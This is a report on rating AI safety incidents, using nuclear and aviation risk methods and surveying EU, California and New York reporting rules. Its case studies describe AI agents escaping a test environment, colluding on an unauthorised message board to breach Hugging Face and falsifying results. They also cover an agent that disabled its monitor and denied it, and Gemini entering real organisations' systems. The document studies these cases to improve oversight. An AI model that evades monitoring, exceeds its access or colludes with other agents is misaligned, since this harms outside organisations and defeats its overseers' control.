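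Legal duties to report incidents mostly begin at the fourth stage. The table covers three sets of rules for developers of advanced models. A company that only uses someone else's agents, like the one in the worked case, is generally not subject to any of them.

| Rules | What developers must report | Other duties that may apply to a harmless outage |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents that a model caused or may have caused | Assess continuously whether safeguards work, and keep records before an incident happens |
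| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Follow the company's own published safety framework, and send summaries of internal risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours of learning of them | The same as in California |

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a developer that must report when its model has caused, or may well have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A safety layer outage without any suspected harm does not fit that description. It could still matter under the code, because signatories recognise that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work, and they must review their safety framework if they have good reason to doubt that it is adequate.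 A log of degraded layers is also the kind of record the European Commission wants from before an incident, because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the harm.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)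 Act* has the same four categories.

A faulty update that turns off a monitor is therefore not a critical safety incident in either state unless harm follows. The case of the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor and then denied it to the programmer is closer to the fourth category, because it involved monitoring and a false statement. Whether it qualifies would depend on whether the agent meant to deceive OpenAI and whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A significance rating could help answer the second question, but only if the end state it used was a catastrophe as the law defines it, rather than leaked code.

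Earlier versions of both states' laws were broader. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee records that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists some critical failures among the examples. That wording might have included a failed safeguard that hurt nobody. The governor signed the narrower version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

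The duty to follow a published framework may cover more outages than the duty to report incidents. If a large developer states in its framework that a monitor reads everything its internal agents do, and the monitor is off for ten days, the developer may have violated the framework even if no agent misbehaved. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both states also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that finds a gap in its monitoring and keeps claiming full coverage would have trouble relying on that exception.

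These penalties give developers a reason to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate monitoring" is harder to violate than a commitment to monitor every session, but it is also less useful to the public. Large developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A serious finding about an internal monitor belongs in that assessment if it changes the assessment's conclusion.

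Regulators could require companies to report every finding above a certain grade, whether or not it led to harm. This would reveal weak layers before anyone was hurt, and other companies could check for the same fault. But if a Severe grade brings publicity or a fine, a company that grades its own findings has a reason to choose Major instead. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. US aviation partly separates the two purposes through at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. AI regulators could similarly set up a confidential channel for harmless outages and keep mandatory reports for harm and for models that deceive their developers. Companies that use the channel should send each grade with its inputs, so that the regulator can recalculate the grade.

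## Rating an incident after it has happened

The rating of the ten-day monitor outage had to allow for the chance that the agent would attempt a leak. If the agent did attempt one and something stopped it, the rater has to treat the attempt, and the failure of the layers that missed it, as given and estimate how likely a leak was from that point on. The result can be much higher than the rating of the outage.

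### The calculation for an event

When a nuclear plant has an event such as a sudden loss of power, the NRC's analysts set the probability of that event to 1. They also treat any equipment that failed during the event, and any step that operators got wrong, as certain to fail. They set all other kinds of initiating event to zero. The result is the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP. Subtracting the baseline, which uses the normal frequency of the event and normal failure rates, gives the increase:

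ICCDP = CCDP − baseline core damage probability

The calculation typically covers the 24 hours after the event begins. It assigns equipment that worked its ordinary probability of failure, because treating its success as certain would give every event without core damage a score of zero.

Suppose the coding agent tries to send code outside on the sixth day of the outage. The action gate misses the attempt and the permissions block it. The attempt is now certain, the gate has failed, the monitor is off, and the permissions still miss 1 attempt in 10. The conditional probability of a leak is therefore 0.1. The baseline for the ten days was 0.0019, so the increase is 0.098, about 12 times the 0.0081 for the outage alone. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

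The conditional probability no longer depends on the rate of attempts, which is often the least certain input. If the agent normally attempted a leak once in 10 million actions instead of once in 100,000, the outage would rate 0.00008, but the incident would still rate 0.1. An incident is also evidence that the assumed rate was too low, so the company should revisit other ratings that use that rate.

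Some initiating events happen several times a year, so setting their number to 1 would describe an unusually quiet year. For these events, the NRC adds one to the normal annual frequency. A chatbot company that expects 200 serious misuse attempts a year would use 201 in its calculation, and the increase in calculated risk would be the risk from one extra attempt.

### Nuclear precursors

The NRC has looked for near-accidents since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For degraded conditions, the programme applies the same thresholds to the increase in the probability of core damage.

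In August 2020 a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. Emergency diesel generators supplied power and the reactor core was unharmed. NRC analysts still put the conditional probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below the threshold for a significant precursor. Colour ratings apply only to deficient performance, so the storm could not receive one by itself.

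An AI company could keep a similar list to check its own estimates. Suppose it records 40 incidents in a year, each with an estimated 1 in 20 conditional probability of serious harm, and none leads to serious harm. If the estimates are right and the incidents are independent, there is a 13% chance of such a year, so one is only weak evidence against the estimates. The chance of three in a row is only 0.2%, and after that the company should conclude that its estimates are too high or that it is failing to notice harm.

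### Aviation's alternative

Few AI companies could defend a probability for every layer. European aviation authorities use a method that needs less data, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which the EU set out in Delegated Regulation 2020/2034. An assessor identifies the worst likely accident if the occurrence had escalated, and gives its severity a letter. For example, two airliners that pass too close together could have collided. The assessor then identifies the barriers that remained between the occurrence and that accident, such as a collision warning or a late manoeuvre by the pilots. Each barrier has a fixed weight, and the total gives a number, which is combined with the letter to form the score.

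The scheme distinguishes a barrier that stopped the accident from the barriers that remained behind it. It also distinguishes barriers known to have remained from those the assessor only assumes remained. The second distinction would be useful in AI incident reports, where a company may list a safeguard without knowing whether it was working.

The weights are a matter of judgement and reflect how aircraft accidents happen, so an AI company could not use them unchanged. The score also depends heavily on which accident the assessor considers likely. Despite these limits, assessors can use the scheme to compare incidents when they have enough evidence to list the barriers in order but not to estimate a probability.

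### The Hugging Face breach, layer by layer

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the test environment, ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

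Isolation was the main preventive layer, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters that block hacking. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from one another. But by 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of that service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

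Monitoring produced several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected port scanning. Another alert followed on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents made the package service unavailable. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research tests.

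Escalation failed twice. After the June alert, responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and get through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had controlled the service as administrators, but the detection and response leaders did not recognise how significant the communication between agents was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

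People responded too late to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and their last meaningful activity there was on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents' activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials, but a slower response would have given them time to try. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on 20 July.

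Two weeks passed between the June alert and the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems, so OpenAI had ample time to act. In the time test for human responders, detection and action could both have been quick enough, but staff wrongly decided that the run could continue. A faster alarm would not have helped if they had made the same decision.

### What a rating in late June would have said

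Nuclear analysts start rating an event before the investigation ends. Under the NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), they may produce a first estimate within four to eight hours of receiving the relevant information. The NRC uses this estimate to decide what kind of inspection team to send. Inspectors also check equipment that was not used during the event, because the event would have been more dangerous without it.

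OpenAI could have made a similar estimate on 27 June. The initiating event, agents probing OpenAI's network, had already happened. A suitable end state would have been an agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

| Layer | What people at OpenAI knew by 27 June | Credit in a cautious rating |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off on purpose | None |
| Isolation inside OpenAI's network | Agents were using a shared service to reach further | None |
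| Barrier to the internet | One team had seen disallowed access in May | None until someone confirmed a repair |
| OpenAI's responders | They had seen the alert and left the run going | None unless a stopping rule existed |
| Outside organisations' defences | Untested against such agents | One point, assumed |

The most optimistic defensible rating would give one point each to the internet barrier, the responders and the outside organisation, making the conditional probability of unauthorised access 1 in 1,000. The cautious rating gives a point only to the outside organisation, so the probability is 1 in 10. None of these points is based on a measurement, and the true probability could have been outside this range.

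Even a range this wide could have supported a decision. If a breach would be at least 1,000 times as bad as pausing the evaluation, pausing was worthwhile at every point in the range. The range would also have shown the staff that they needed to check that afternoon whether the internet access seen in May was still possible and what would make them stop the run.

To be fair, such a rating must use only what people knew at the time. Agents had gained administrator control the evening before the alert, but responders did not discover this until 5 July. A rating dated 27 June should therefore leave out both this and the choice of Hugging Face as a target. The company can add a second rating that uses everything it later learned. That rating would estimate the danger better, but the first is the one to use for judging the staff's decision.

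The rating also depends on what the responders knew at the time. OpenAI does not say whether the responders in June had heard about the internet access another team saw in May. If they had not, they could reasonably have given the internet barrier one point, which would have lowered the cautious rating from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Their lack of that information would then be a separate finding, because each team held part of the evidence.

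The strongest defence of the June decision is that security teams see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of similar alerts its staff had handled, so outsiders can't calculate how often stopping would have been unnecessary. A company could test for hindsight bias by removing the outcome from the June file, mixing it with a dozen harmless alerts, and asking someone unfamiliar with the case to rate them all. If that person rated most of the harmless alerts as highly as the June alert, the rating would not have distinguished it from them.

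That defence is weaker here than for an ordinary alert, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for severe alerts from its new reasoning monitors. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like this, nobody would have needed to estimate anything on 27 June.

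The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, even judged only on what was known at the time. OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over the service, and the new runs used the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI had blocked the known weaknesses, but its report mentions no test of whether the rebuilt service could withstand agents like those that had defeated the old one. A rater on 7 July should therefore have given the rebuilt service no credit as a barrier until it had passed such a test.

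Some incident rules would have required action before anyone was harmed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) notes that nuclear and aviation rules count near misses as incidents. It proposes that AI developers write a safety case covering threats to national security and report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in it. If OpenAI had made a claim about isolation, the June alert would have weakened it. But the proposal covers publicly deployed systems, and the model behind most of the attack was internal, though Ortega suggests that such safety cases could in principle cover internal use too.

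### What stood between the breach and worse harm

Rating the incident today against the end state used in June is pointless because that end state, the access, has already happened. The rater needs a worse end state, such as tampered code reaching Hugging Face's users. The table sorts the layers against that harm into those that failed, those that remained and those that stopped the sequence, a distinction taken from aviation.

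| Layer | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation | Failed | Agents reached the internet and Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Failed | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach a week after it ended |
| Hugging Face's internal access limits | Partly failed | They blocked some requests, but agents gained administrator-level access elsewhere |
| Hugging Face's control of code changes | Assumed to have remained | An agent proposed a change to private code, and it was never merged or released |
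| Hugging Face's detection and containment | Stopped the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| The agents' own restraint | Unknown | Nobody has tested whether they would have gone further |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Its response therefore didn't depend on OpenAI's failed monitoring, and this independence made the response a valuable last layer. OpenAI should still not count that response among its own safety layers, because OpenAI could not check or maintain another company's defences. A fair report would give the risk both with and without the victim's response.

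The record isn't sufficient to estimate a probability for this end state. OpenAI reports that the proposed code change was closed without a merge, but doesn't say whether a reviewer rejected it or the agent withdrew it. Only a rejection would be evidence about the review process. Many agents' runs also ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack slowed. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. If a time limit ended them, it acted as an accidental safety layer that nobody had counted.

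OpenAI and the investigators also agreed that the investigation would not cover the facts that matter most for rating the event: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and they could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

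Some of the evidence is also less reliable than its volume suggests. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

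There is better evidence about what triggered the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks might have prevented many of the initiating events, but we can't tell how many from this figure, because unsolved tasks also kept agents working for longer.

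OpenAI also tested safeguards that were absent from the evaluation. The instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In separate preliminary tests, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The first result concerns how often an attack starts, so it does not count when rating an attack that has already begun. The reviewer could count as a later safety layer if it also blocked the actions. OpenAI ran both tests after the breach, knowing what the agents had done.

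The increase over the baseline includes the effect of the missing filters if a rater compares the breach with a normal product, but not if the rater compares it with a normal evaluation, where the filters are meant to be off. The conditional probability is the same either way, because an event assessment counts every missing layer, whatever the reason. A company should therefore report the conditional probability alongside the increase, so that the choice of baseline doesn't hide a deliberate decision to run without safeguards.

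### Whether a model's restraint counts as a layer

People who studied the breach noticed that the agents did not try to do as much damage as they could have. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Agents with that aim have little reason to destroy data, but they might have done so if it had helped them pass.

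An incident involving Google's Gemini is a clearer example of a model stopping. Raftari, citing Reuters and The Guardian, describes a security evaluation that the testing company Irregular ran in May 2026. The environment was supposed to be closed but had an internet connection, and Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations. Google said that Gemini believed the sites were part of its test and stopped in all three cases.

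Whether this restraint worked depends on the end state being considered. It failed to prevent unauthorised access all three times, because Gemini stopped only after getting in, but it may have prevented lasting damage each time. Raftari similarly argues that stopping after access cannot replace a check on whether the agent is authorised to enter.

Three successes out of three justify at most 0.2 points of credit. Even that assumes the cases were independent, although they came from one evaluation programme and perhaps from one version of the model. The public accounts do not say which version it was, how long it had access or what data it saw, and there is no independent assessment of the impact. It is also unclear whether Gemini stopped in each case because it recognised a real target or because it had found what it was searching for.

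Google reportedly did not disclose the cases at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. An event rating would depend on what would have happened if Gemini had continued, and which other layer would then have stopped it. No public evidence establishes either one.

Raters could reasonably give a model some credit for restraint. A model that detects partway through that its target is real has new information, so having started does not prove that it will continue. If it reliably stops at that point, a rating that ignores this will overstate the risk. The model can also stop itself faster than human responders can intervene.

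The Hugging Face breach shows that this credit could be badly misleading. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but believed it would help the group. If a company had counted the agents' judgement as a safety layer that would keep them from joining, the measured credit for that layer would have been less than 0.05 points.

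The company also could not have counted 533 separate chances for an agent to refuse, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and read the same messages. An argument that persuaded one could persuade the others, which is a common-cause failure inside a single layer. An agent that refuses to join also does nothing to stop the rest unless it can alert a person.

Replays would give better evidence. Anthropic's research model stopped in the original run but backed off in only about 5.5% of replays. At that rate, three stops in a row would happen about once in 6,000 tries, so Gemini was probably more dependable in its three cases. Google could test this by restarting Gemini many times from just before it stopped, varying the evidence that the target is real and having other agents urge it to continue.

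Until a company has such results, it should leave restraint out of the main rating and show its possible effect separately. Suppose an agent has entered a real system and one other layer, with a miss rate of 1 in 10, stands between it and lasting damage. The main rating is 1 in 10. If replays showed that the model stops half the time in the same situation, the separate figure would be 1 in 20, provided the other layer is no more likely to fail when the model continues. The company should repeat the replays after any change to the model's training, since a model trained to be more persistent may stop less often.
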